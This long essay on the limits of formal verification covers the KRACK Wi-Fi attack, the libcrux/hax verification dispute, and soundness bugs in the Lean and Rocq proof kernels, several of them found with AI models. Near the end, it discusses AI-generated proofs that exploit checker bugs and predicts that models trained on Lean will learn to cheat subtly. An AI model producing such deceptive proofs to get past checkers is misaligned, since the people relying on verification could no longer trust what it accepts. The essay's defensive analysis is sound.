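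Lean's proofs remain valid, so the objection is right about Lean, but the reply is right about the advertising. According to the slides on Lean's website, the AI system "proved the code correct", and readers can't tell from this phrase that the proof doesn't cover the code that opens a ZIP file. It would have been more exact to name the two unproved parts in the title and the proved parts on the slide.

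### What zero bugs can show

Gopinathan calls the absence of memory faults the remarkable result and compares it with Csmith's failure to find bugs in CompCert's proved parts. But Csmith tested for wrong answers, which CompCert's theorem rules out. lean-zip's fuzzers, by contrast, mostly fed damaged files to the decompressor, and the round-trip theorem covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, not files crafted by an attacker.

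The clean result is therefore probably due largely to Lean as a programming language. Ordinary Lean code can't read outside an array, because the programmer must either prove that a position is valid or let the program check it as it runs. The agent that did the fuzzing, which had no information about the theorems, also attributed the result to Lean's type system. The result is good evidence that Lean's compiler preserves this protection. It is much weaker evidence that lean-zip decompresses correctly, because the memory alarms don't go off when a program returns the wrong bytes without crashing.

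The number of executions is also less informative than it looks, because fuzzers don't draw independent random samples. If they did, and every input had reached the verified code, zero failures in 105.8 million would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one input in 35 million causes a failure. The runtime overflow happens for just 24 of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sizes, so random guessing would almost never find it. Fuzzers find such faults because their designers make them try extreme values, such as the largest number that fits in a field. A fault that depends on an ordinary value could go undetected through 100 million runs.

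A test aimed at the missing theorem would give lean-zip and the C library the same files, including damaged ones, and compare what they return. Amazon uses this method to test Cedar, its language for writing access rules. According to Pant, Amazon runs about 100 million random inputs every night through both the Rust program that customers use and a Lean model of it, and releases a version only once the two agree.

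## Verified cryptography: the libcrux dispute and the Wi-Fi key attack

WPA2 is a protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. Before a phone and an access point exchange data, they agree on a fresh session key in four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The phone picks a random number of its own and computes the session key from both numbers and a secret that the two devices already share. It sends its number back.
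3. The access point computes the same key and sends a message that proves it.
4. The phone acknowledges this and installs the key, which means handing it to the code that encrypts data.

In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved by hand, in a logic designed for protocols, that an outsider cannot learn the key and that each device is talking to the right partner. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, described KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range read WPA2 traffic without learning the session key.

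### Using a number twice

WPA2 turns the session key and a packet number into a keystream, a string of bits that looks random. It then XORs the keystream with the data, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The packet number is a nonce, a number that a program must never use twice with the same key, because the same key and nonce produce the same keystream.

Suppose the keystream is 0110 and a phone uses it for two messages, 0101 and 1100. The encrypted messages are 0011 and 1010. An eavesdropper who XORs them gets 1001, which is also the XOR of the original messages, because the keystream cancels out. If he can guess the first message, he can compute the second.

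KRACK makes a phone repeat its packet numbers. If the phone's acknowledgement gets lost, the access point sends message 3 again. The Wi-Fi standard required phones to accept the repeat and reinstall the key, which reset the packet counter. An attacker relays messages between the two devices but holds back the acknowledgement. The phone has already installed the key and sends packets 1, 2 and 3. When the repeated message arrives, the phone reinstalls the same key, and its next packet is number 1 again. The attack was worse on some versions of Android and Linux, where the Wi-Fi software erased its copy of the key after the first installation and so installed an all-zero key the second time.

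The 2005 theorems still hold because the attacker neither learns the session key nor impersonates anyone in the handshake. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the model behind the proof did not state when a device should install the key. Windows and iPhones were not vulnerable to this form of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message.

The fix stopped phones from resetting the counter for a key already in use. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger added key installation and packet counters to the model. They then used Tamarin, an automated protocol prover, to show that the repaired protocol resists such attacks.

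### Thirteen vulnerabilities

A counter can also restart without an attacker's help. hpke-rs, a Rust library for encrypting messages to a public key, kept its message counter in 32 bits. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* explains that the library checked for overflow against a limit of 2⁹⁶ − 1, which a 32-bit number cannot reach. In the builds that users run, the counter wrapped to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the nonces repeated. A program sending 1,000 messages a second in one session would reach that point in about 50 days. Few programs do, but with AES-GCM, a common encryption method, a repeated nonce also lets an attacker recover the key that protects messages from forgery.

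The company behind hpke-rs, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with many formally verified parts. A talk abstract from the OpenSSL Conference (2025) lists Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal among the projects that have adopted libcrux's post-quantum code, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications or proofs. (He calls Cryspen "CE Labs".)

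Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen sells high-assurance software and services. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits, and in 2026 it released a free competitor to hpke-rs. His technical claims are easy to check because they refer to specific lines of public code, but his judgements of severity and motive deserve more caution.

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises. The table gives a fault that fits each type.

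| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model | A substitute for a missing Arm instruction corrupted SHA-3 hashes |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs accepted an all-zero shared secret, which an attacker can force |
| The specification omits a rule that some users need | Anyone can turn one valid ECDSA signature into a second one for the same message |
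| Code that joins verified parts contains a slip | Key generation for Ed25519 signatures modified its random input at the wrong point |
| The specification or the proof is wrong | A definition of multiplication squared its first argument |

The issues differ greatly in severity. Bitcoin forbids the second form of an ECDSA signature, but the ECDSA standard allows it. The Ed25519 error reduced the number of possible keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to search.

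The Arm fault was more serious. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of Arm machine. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) traces this to an unverified fallback function that passed the wrong arguments. The results included incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

Another fault caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the mechanism that keeps replacing a conversation's keys. libcrux has several backends, which are versions of the same algorithm for different processors, and they did not all store the bytes of a number in the same order. For instance, one backend might store 260 as the bytes 1 and 4, meaning 1 × 256 + 4, while another that uses the opposite order would read those bytes as 4 × 256 + 1, or 1,025. Two phones whose backends use different orders derive different keys.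 Testing each backend alone can miss the fault because each reads its own numbers correctly.

### A check that never rejects anything

Two more of the nine faults were in libcrux's code for checking ML-DSA signatures, a post-quantum standard. Each signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, each number's size must be below γ₁ − β, which is 131,072 − 78 = 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports that the verifier used 2γ₁ − β, or 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number larger than 131,072, so the check never rejected anything.

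GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms that the library accepted signatures above the limit. A dishonest signer could therefore make a signature that libcrux accepts and other software rejects. That could split a network whose members must agree on which messages are valid. It does not by itself let anyone forge another person's signature.

No proof covered this check. The build file listed 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, including arithmetic, encoding and type definitions. It set F*, the proof assistant Cryspen uses, to admit the rest, which means accepting them without checking their proofs. These included the top-level code for signing and verifying. Cryspen corrected both verifier faults on 4 March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

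### Cryspen's account

Symbolic Software published its first findings on 5 February 2026. A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that a library that uses formal verification can still have bugs, and that testing and manual review are as essential for it as for any other library. He also described what the proofs cover and what users still have to trust.

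His main evidence was HACL*, an older library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F* code, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C, about 1.3% of the C and assembly code, connect the generated code to particular platforms and have no proof. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unproven 1,800 lines, for example in the handling of byte order on platforms the team did not test.

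The guarantee for HACL* depends on F*, the SMT solver that F* uses, the tool that generates the C code, the C compiler and the system libraries. For libcrux, users have to trust F*, the Rust compiler and hax, the tool that translates Rust into F*. Bhargavan said that libcrux was still a pre-release library, that not all of it was verified, and that Cryspen had no proof that compiled code keeps secrets from leaking through its timing. In July 2026, RustSec, a database of Rust vulnerabilities, published an advisory about a timing problem of this kind. A libcrux function for AES-GCM did not run in constant time when it checked a message's authentication tag.

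Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code. He had introduced the Arm fault himself, in code that never ran on the machines he used for testing. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and invited readers to report any. He also announced clearer documentation of what the proofs cover.

Symbolic Software complained that he had left out four of its findings, including the repeating nonces. In a separate post, it accused Cryspen of closing its four proposed fixes, blocking its account and then applying the fixes without credit. According to the same post, Cryspen had called Symbolic Software's disclosures "irresponsible".

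### Errors in the specification and proof

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, accepted the invitation. Its report *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors in the material for ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for agreeing on a key.

ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, it computes 3,329 × x / 2^d and rounds to the nearest integer. Since integer division rounds down, a program first has to add half the divisor, 2^(d−1). Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and is the right constant for the opposite operation. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832, but the answer should be 0. (Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input. They agree on some: with d = 11, both turn 0 into 0.)

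The Rust code used the correct constant, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build admitted the module that linked the two, meaning F* accepted it without checking that they matched. The second error went undetected for the same reason. The specification added two polynomials in different mathematical representations without first converting one of them, while the Rust code did the conversion correctly.

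The third error was in a proof. A supporting lemma stated that a function which reads 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4,095, returns only numbers that fit in one bit. F* should have rejected the lemma, but the build skipped slow proofs by default. Cryspen's status table still listed the module as proved correct. IronFleet's build tool had also reported success when its prover had not run, but that was an accident.

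Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository must reverify all the code. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned on the slow proofs. If that is right, the reverification he described included modules whose proofs F* accepted without checking them.

He made his statement before these errors were published, so he was not responding to them. His claim about verified code holds if "code" means the Rust that users run, which was correct in all three cases. But some of that Rust had not been verified, although the documentation listed it as verified. The absence of bugs in it was therefore weaker evidence for the proofs than it appeared, though it was still evidence about the code. A blogger, bshastry, compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other implementations in about 10 million runs and found no disagreement.

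### A multiplication that squares

The fourth error concerned AVX2, a set of Intel instructions that process several numbers at once. F* cannot look inside a processor, so Cryspen had to describe what each instruction does. One definition that these descriptions used was meant to multiply x by y:

```
mul(x, y) = x * x
```

For 3 and 5 it gives 9 instead of 15. The same file stated several properties of `mul` without proof, including that multiplying by zero gives zero. F* accepts such statements as axioms.

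The definition and this axiom contradict each other. The definition makes mul(1, 0) equal to 1, and the axiom makes it equal to 0, so 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by a − b gives a − b = 0, so any two numbers a and b are equal. Anyone who uses both can prove that any program's output equals the output the standard requires.

Cryspen had hidden the definition from F*'s solver, which could use only the axioms. Those axioms describe real multiplication correctly, so Symbolic Software goes too far in concluding that the proofs would succeed whether or not the code was correct. Changing the second x to y makes the definition agree with the axioms, and any proof that relied only on the axioms still holds. The error did not affect the running program either, because the processor multiplies correctly. But until someone fixed the definition and reran the proofs, a user could not tell which proofs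 had relied on the faulty version.

None of the four errors gave a user a wrong result, whereas the unverified code broke decryption in Signal. A false axiom or a wrong specification is still more dangerous than an unproved function. Testers know to examine an unproved function, and if it is wrong, some input will show it. No test of the running program can reveal a false axiom, because the axiom is not part of that program, and the successful proof leads testers to look elsewhere. A false axiom can also invalidate every proof that uses it, while a fault in an unproved function affects only the code that depends on it.

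A wrong specification can lead someone to break correct code. An engineer who finally ran the ML-KEM proof would see it fail, and might change the Rust code to match the specification. A second proof, about the specification itself, can guard against this. Almeida and colleagues proved that their formal version of the draft ML-KEM standard is secure under a mathematical assumption, and that two fast implementations match it. If developers can run the specification, testing it against the standard's published examples would also probably catch an error that mangled encrypted messages.

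### What hax leaves out

The libcrux proofs are about F* code that hax generates from the library's Rust code. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) argues that this translation can lose properties that matter for security. He groups the gaps into inaccurate translation, operations whose behaviour is assumed in F* without proof, and commands that let developers insert unproved facts.

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* illustrates them with five small programs. In one, an addition can overflow. The F* model treats overflow as an error that stops the program, as Rust's debug builds do, but in release builds the sum wraps around and the program continues. Verified callers must prove that their inputs are too small to cause an overflow, so the danger comes from unverified callers.

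Another program implements the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The hax library declares that rotation takes two numbers and returns one, but doesn't define the result. F* therefore cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15. The standard's test examples would catch such a mistake, so the gap matters most to someone who relies on the proof instead of testing.

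In a third example, Kobeissi wrote a function that sets a bit it should clear, followed by a command to assume that the bit is clear. The command does nothing in Rust but becomes an axiom in F*. The axiom contradicts the line before it, so F* accepts any claim about the rest of the function. Signing a message and checking the signature still works, so a simple test would not reveal the fault.

F* fully accepted these three programs. The other two used `while` loops, and by default hax gave each loop a countdown that was always zero. F* requires the countdown to fall on each pass, which a constant cannot do, so F* could prove nothing about what the loops do. Both programs failed the full check, but because of an unrelated limitation in F*. ML-DSA signing uses a `while` loop to discard candidate signatures that could reveal the secret key.

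Kobeissi wrote the programs to exploit these gaps, so they show what hax permits, not that libcrux has the same faults. He confirmed that hax produces real proof obligations for arithmetic and loops with a fixed range, and that F* rejects code that violates them. He notified the maintainers before publishing. The default countdown needed only a one-line fix, but closing some other gaps would require a different translation method.

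### Telling users where the proof ends

Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same five types of failure in both, but the developers handled them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon claims to have verified only parts of its libraries, reruns the proofs automatically after every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has proved for which processors. Users of such a library can check whether a proof covers the version on their machine.

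*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* shows how brief such a statement can be. This 2026 paper describes CRYPTOPROVER, an AI system that writes proofs for existing libraries. The paper lists the axioms among the system's trusted inputs and says that for one library the proof covers the portable backend but not the faster processor-specific ones. Someone running one of those faster backends on a server therefore knows that the proof does not apply.

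Users can also check a developer's claims themselves, without special tools. Kobeissi's paper proposes a review in four steps:

1. Search the code and build files for modules that the prover skips or admits.
2. Compare the constants, steps and ranges in the formal specification with the published standard.
3. Confirm that the prover actually receives the statements it is supposed to prove.
4. Compare the documentation and advertising with what the build does.

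The first and third steps would have exposed the unchecked proofs in libcrux. The second would have found the wrong ML-KEM constant, which had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

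## Lean and Rocq: errors in the proof checkers

The false axiom in libcrux could affect only the proofs that used it, but if a proof kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, its approval of any proof is unreliable.

If a proof kernel accepts both a statement A and its opposite, not-A, it can be made to accept any other statement P. Since A holds, "A or P" holds too. But not-A rules out A, so P must hold. Proof assistants have a built-in statement called False, which no valid proof can establish. Any statement follows from a proof of False in a single step, including both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation. People who hunt for soundness bugs therefore try to prove False.

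A soundness bug does not make existing theorems false. Most of these bugs need an input that nobody would write by accident, so a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to depend on one. These bugs matter when someone may be trying to get a proof accepted whether or not it is correct.

### Five levels of checking in Lean

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs from malicious ones, and treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. The distinction matters because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, programs that run while Lean processes the file. Tactics are metaprograms, and most are harmless. But a metaprogram can also change what Lean does when it reads the word "theorem", or overwrite the user's copy of Lean, as *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out in a post by two formal-methods practitioners who sign as Max and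 Thomas.

The guide describes four checks of increasing strictness and expects independent checkers to become a fifth.

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | The proof kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, given the files it imports | The imported files contain no unfinished proofs or false axioms |
| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs, extra axioms and native evaluation | No metaprogram slipped in an unchecked theorem |
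| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the proof kernel | The stored files are well formed, and no metaprogram changed the statement's meaning or tampered with the computer |
| comparator | Checks the proof out of reach of its author's code, against a statement the user wrote | The official proof kernel, comparator itself and its sandbox |
| comparator with independent checkers | Other proof kernels recheck the same proof | No bug or combination of bugs gets a false proof past all of them |

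Every level also relies on Lean's logic being consistent and on the user having written the right statement.

To use comparator, a user writes the theorem's statement in their own file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should stop the proof's metaprograms from affecting anything else, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the exported proof with the proof kernel and compares the theorem proved with the user's statement. The exported file contains no code to run, so a dishonest author can influence the outcome only through its mathematical expressions.

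Jason Rute (2025) had asked for something like this in a discussion among Lean users. Rute wanted a tool that was reasonably safe to use on AI-generated proofs and proof bounties, and wanted Lean's developers to treat any way to bypass it as seriously as a bug in the proof kernel.

### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used the compiler

Some proofs depend on a long calculation. Lean's proof kernel can carry it out step by step under Lean's rules, but this may be slow. With native evaluation, Lean instead compiles the calculation, runs it as machine code and accepts the answer as an axiom. This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with any fast code that a library substitutes for a logical definition, because the code may not match the definition.

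The security firm Trail of Bits found such a disagreement in a function that extracts part of a string, and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. When asked for one byte at a very high position, the function should return the empty string under its logical definition, because nothing is there. The compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove by its ordinary rules that the result was empty, and by native evaluation that it was not. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor displayed check marks for the proof.

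The false proof passes the first check in the table but not the second. Lean normally lists up to three standard axioms for a theorem, but here it listed a fourth, which native evaluation had added. Lean4checker and comparator cannot check proofs of this kind because they have no access to the compiler. The proof kernel applied its rules correctly, but to a false axiom.

The bug was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. According to the guide, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, where the extra code doesn't change and has been reviewed. Anyone who accepts a stranger's proof that uses native evaluation also has to trust any substitutions the stranger's libraries make.

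### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several proof kernels. It worked for about 72 hours with hints from experts. It found seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean.

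Seven is a large number for Rocq, since MetaCoq's developers wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. But Stérin cautioned that the hints for Rocq were more precise than those for Lean, so the experiment does not show that Lean's proof kernel is safer. Still, an AI model with expert guidance found faults that years of ordinary use had not exposed.

Lean's clean result did not last. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for a release on 22 July, describes a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker could exploit it only through a metaprogram running in the same process as the proof kernel, and such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator. A more serious bug followed three days later.

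### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, which is nearly a century old, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, having used AI assistance to produce the disproof. It was wrong, but Lean's proof kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a different, verified proof checker. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had investigated the compression library lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers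 pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

The fault was in how the proof kernel handled nested definitions, which use the data type being defined inside another type. For example, a tree might be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. Some types take an argument that none of their data mentions, called a phantom parameter. In nested definitions, the auxiliary type omitted these arguments, so the kernel never checked them. A dishonest author could supply a meaningless expression as such an argument and use it to derive False.

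Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks these arguments first. Triggering it required a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the proof kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug also worked against comparator, because comparator exports the finished definition and passes it to the same kernel.

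*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces long extracts from De Moura's account of the incident. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's proof kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component of a structured value, such as the first coordinate of a point, nanoda did not check that the expression named the right type. Kumar's disproof hid such an expression in the place that Lean's proof kernel did not inspect. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported.

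Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of these definitions. Running lean4lean as a third checker would therefore probably not have exposed the false disproof, but running an up-to-date nanoda would have.

The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-72844*, differs from de Moura's account by listing the missing type check on extracted components, as well as the unchecked arguments, as a fault in Lean's own proof kernel. If that is right, the official kernel and the old nanoda had more in common than de Moura suggests. Lean's August release added a check on the names in such expressions, but the release notes describe it as hardening, not as a fix for a known bug.

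### De Moura's claim about independent checkers

The Collatz disproof got past two checkers through two different bugs. De Moura had argued in March 2026 that anyone trying to cheat would have to exploit the same bug in every checker, which this case shows is false as stated.

Suppose two checkers have ten undiscovered bugs each and share none of them. An attacker can't use the same bug to fool both, but he could try to exploit a different bug in each with a single proof. Most of the 100 possible pairs probably can't be combined this way, but he needs only one that can.

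In his account of the incident, de Moura concluded more modestly that checking with an independent proof kernel still works, since the false disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Updates matter because bug reports are public. Once a bug in one checker has been reported, an attacker whose target runs an old copy of that checker needs to find a bug only in the other. Kumar thought the timing of the nanoda report was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report.

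Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested another reason that both bugs surfaced at about the same time: AI models had become good enough to find them. If so, two checkers with different code can still become vulnerable in the same month.

### The August fixes

Lean's developers then reviewed the proof kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve changes, including the two July fixes. It also states whether most of the soundness problems affected comparator users.

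| Effect | Faults |
|---|---|
| Could get a false proof past comparator | Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz bug); failure to recognise some types that might turn out to be statements |
| Could get a false proof past Lean, but not past comparator | Undefined variables in one kind of definition (Hulin's bug); a fault in the module system; clashes with names the proof kernel uses internally |
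| Possibly a soundness problem, but did not affect comparator | Other missing checks for undefined variables |
| Not known to allow a false proof | Six changes, mostly extra checks |

Comparator therefore stopped at least three of the five definite soundness bugs. The other two affected it because they were in the proof kernel's handling of the mathematics, which comparator relies on. The notes recommend using an external checker such as nanoda to guard against bugs like these.

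### Three more proofs of False

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published on 14 September, reports three more ways to prove False that the review missed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models. Each needs a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who write their own.

One of the three involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, because only a proof's existence matters. The proof kernel must therefore prevent anyone from extracting data from a proof. If one proof of a statement contained the number 0 and another contained 1, extracting the numbers would give 0 = 1. To prevent this, the kernel has to determine which types are statements. When it could not, it sometimes treated a type as not being a statement instead of rejecting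 the expression, which allowed the author to extract the data.

Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, so two separately written programs had the same fault, which is the situation de Moura's claim describes. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug. In July, a current nanoda would have caught the false proof and lean4lean would not, while in September the reverse was probably true. Someone relying on one independent checker would have been protected in only one of the two cases.

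Another fault was in how Lean's proof kernel reused the results of equality checks. Proof kernels constantly have to decide whether two expressions are equal, and Lean's stored earlier answers to save time. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it recorded that A equals C. This inference is valid, but the kernel's own test could not always confirm it directly, so its answer about A and C depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a rule for computing with a type, and the rule contradicted its own stated type. An OpenAI agent built two different proofs of False from the bug report, and nanoda rejected both.

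The third fault was in Lean's runtime, not in the proof kernel's logic. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory, so that it can free the object when the count reaches zero. An attacker could make this 32-bit count wrap around. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could corrupt the proof kernel's data and lead to a proof of False. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so the bug did not affect it.

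The September release also requires a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for large whole numbers, because bugs in older versions could cause unsound results in Lean. The proof kernel is only a few thousand lines of code, but it depends on a memory manager and an arithmetic library that other programmers wrote for other purposes.

### Thirty-six checkers

Lean's developers have responded partly by encouraging more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and assembly. Lean's official proof kernel and two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, each rejected all 97 invalid proofs.

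Some of those 97 tests come from past mistakes. A definition of the natural numbers comes with a rule for computing functions on them, which starts with a value for 0 and applies a given step to get from each number to the next. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, the submitted file contains a false rule that always returns the value for 0. A checker should work out the correct rule and compare the submitted rule with it. A faulty checker compares the submitted rule with itself and finds a match. Until it was fixed, Bailey's program, Nanoda, accepted a proof of False based on this rule.

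The arena also shows that separate programmers can make the same mistake. Six of the 36 checkers accepted the same invalid proof about nested types, and judging by their names, the six come from four projects. The errors of Knight and Leveson's students overlapped in the same way. Not all 36 checkers are independent, however. The list includes several pairs of closely related programs, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* specifically describes kiota as "not a nanoda fork".

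A checker can also be too strict. Lean4lean rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs, including a large one named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A wrong rejection is safer than a wrong acceptance, but it makes the checker's rejections less reliable as evidence that a proof is invalid. If lean4lean is the only checker to reject a new proof, someone has to find out whether the proof is invalid or lean4lean is wrong.

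Major mathematical results now depend on these checkers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the proof through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later. It adds that a bug in one version of the proof kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is a reasonable expectation for an accidental error in one proof, but the bug that affected both the official kernel and nanoda in September is a counterexample for proofs designed to deceive.

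### A bet on the next false proof

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two authors on whether a false proof will pass Lean's software checks and also mislead its experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw could be a misleading theorem statement or a bug in Lean.

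Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them. Max thinks training AI models to produce proofs that Lean accepts will teach some of them to cheat, and that the cheats will become too subtle for a quick review to catch. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, thinks a cheat would have to look normal under too many different checks to escape notice. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof got past the proof kernel, but Lean reports an error if someone writes the same definition as ordinary source code. Reviewers could run this test automatically on every definition in a suspicious proof.

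Thomas's argument is strongest for short proofs. He concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof is "a completely different story", and a proof of 17 million lines has many places to hide one. But his test and many others like it can be automated, so they can be run on long proofs too, though they have to check for the right kind of irregularity.

### Proving a proof kernel correct

More checkers make an undetected error less likely but don't rule one out. Carneiro wants to go further and prove lean4lean correct, and describes formally specifying Lean's rules, proving facts about them, and then proving that parts of the checker follow them. The work exposed one soundness bug, which Lean's developers then fixed.

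The proof is unfinished. According to Max and Thomas's post, nested types, which the Collatz disproof exploited, are one of the last parts of Lean's rules that still need formalising. The faulty code that lean4lean had copied was in its unverified part. The post also notes that Lean lacks a complete mathematical specification of its rules, which in practice are whatever the proof kernel accepts. A correctness proof needs such a specification to compare the code with.

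Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models takes a different approach. It translates Lean's complicated type definitions into simpler ones and checks the translation. A proof kernel for the simpler definitions would be easier to verify. The tool already rejects both of the OpenAI agent's proofs of False.

Verification has progressed further for proof kernels with simpler logics. Candle, which Kumar helped develop, is a verified proof kernel that runs on CakeML. For Rocq, the MetaCoq project has verified a type checker that covers most of the official proof kernel's logic, though not its module system.

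Even with a complete proof, lean4lean would depend on software that has to be trusted. It is a compiled Lean program, so the overflowing memory counter could have corrupted it however well Carneiro had verified its code. Lean's kernel also checks the proof about lean4lean, so a soundness bug in the kernel could hide a mistake in that proof. Rechecking the proof with nanoda would reduce this risk.

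### The limit set by Gödel's theorem

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This result, his second incompleteness theorem, applies to Lean and Rocq. If Lean is consistent, nobody can use it to prove that its rules never lead to False. Such a proof would therefore show that Lean is inconsistent, since every statement has a proof in an inconsistent system, including the statement that the system is consistent.

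The theorem does not prevent people from verifying a proof kernel, however. The claim that a proof kernel never accepts a proof of False combines two others:

1. The program accepts a proof only if the rules of the logic allow it.
2. The rules of the logic do not allow a proof of False.

The correctness of Lean's checker is a claim about a program, like the theorems about seL4 and CompCert, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving it in Lean. But Lean cannot prove that its own logic is consistent without assumptions from outside. A 2019 argument on paper shows that the logic is consistent if a strong form of ordinary set theory is. Most mathematicians would accept that assumption, though nobody can prove it without assuming something stronger. MetaCoq has the same limitation. Its developers assume, as an axiom, that every computation in Rocq's logic ends. This axiom implies that the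 logic is consistent, so they could not have proved the axiom in Rocq.

In practice, the problems have been with the first claim. De Moura described the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory, and the faults in the August and September release notes were also mistakes in code. Verification could have prevented many of these mistakes.

*A self-verifying theorem prover* describes an older project with a series of eleven proof checkers, each accepting more powerful steps than the one before. Level 1 allows only the most basic steps, such as substituting a value for a variable, while Level 11 resembles a practical prover. Level 1 can check a proof that anything Level 2 accepts could also be proved in Level 1, using more steps. Level 2 can check the same for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, so anyone who trusts Level 1 can trust all eleven. The project relies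 on people to read Level 1, a very short program, and agree that it is right.

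## Solvers and neural-network verifiers: tools with a larger trusted base

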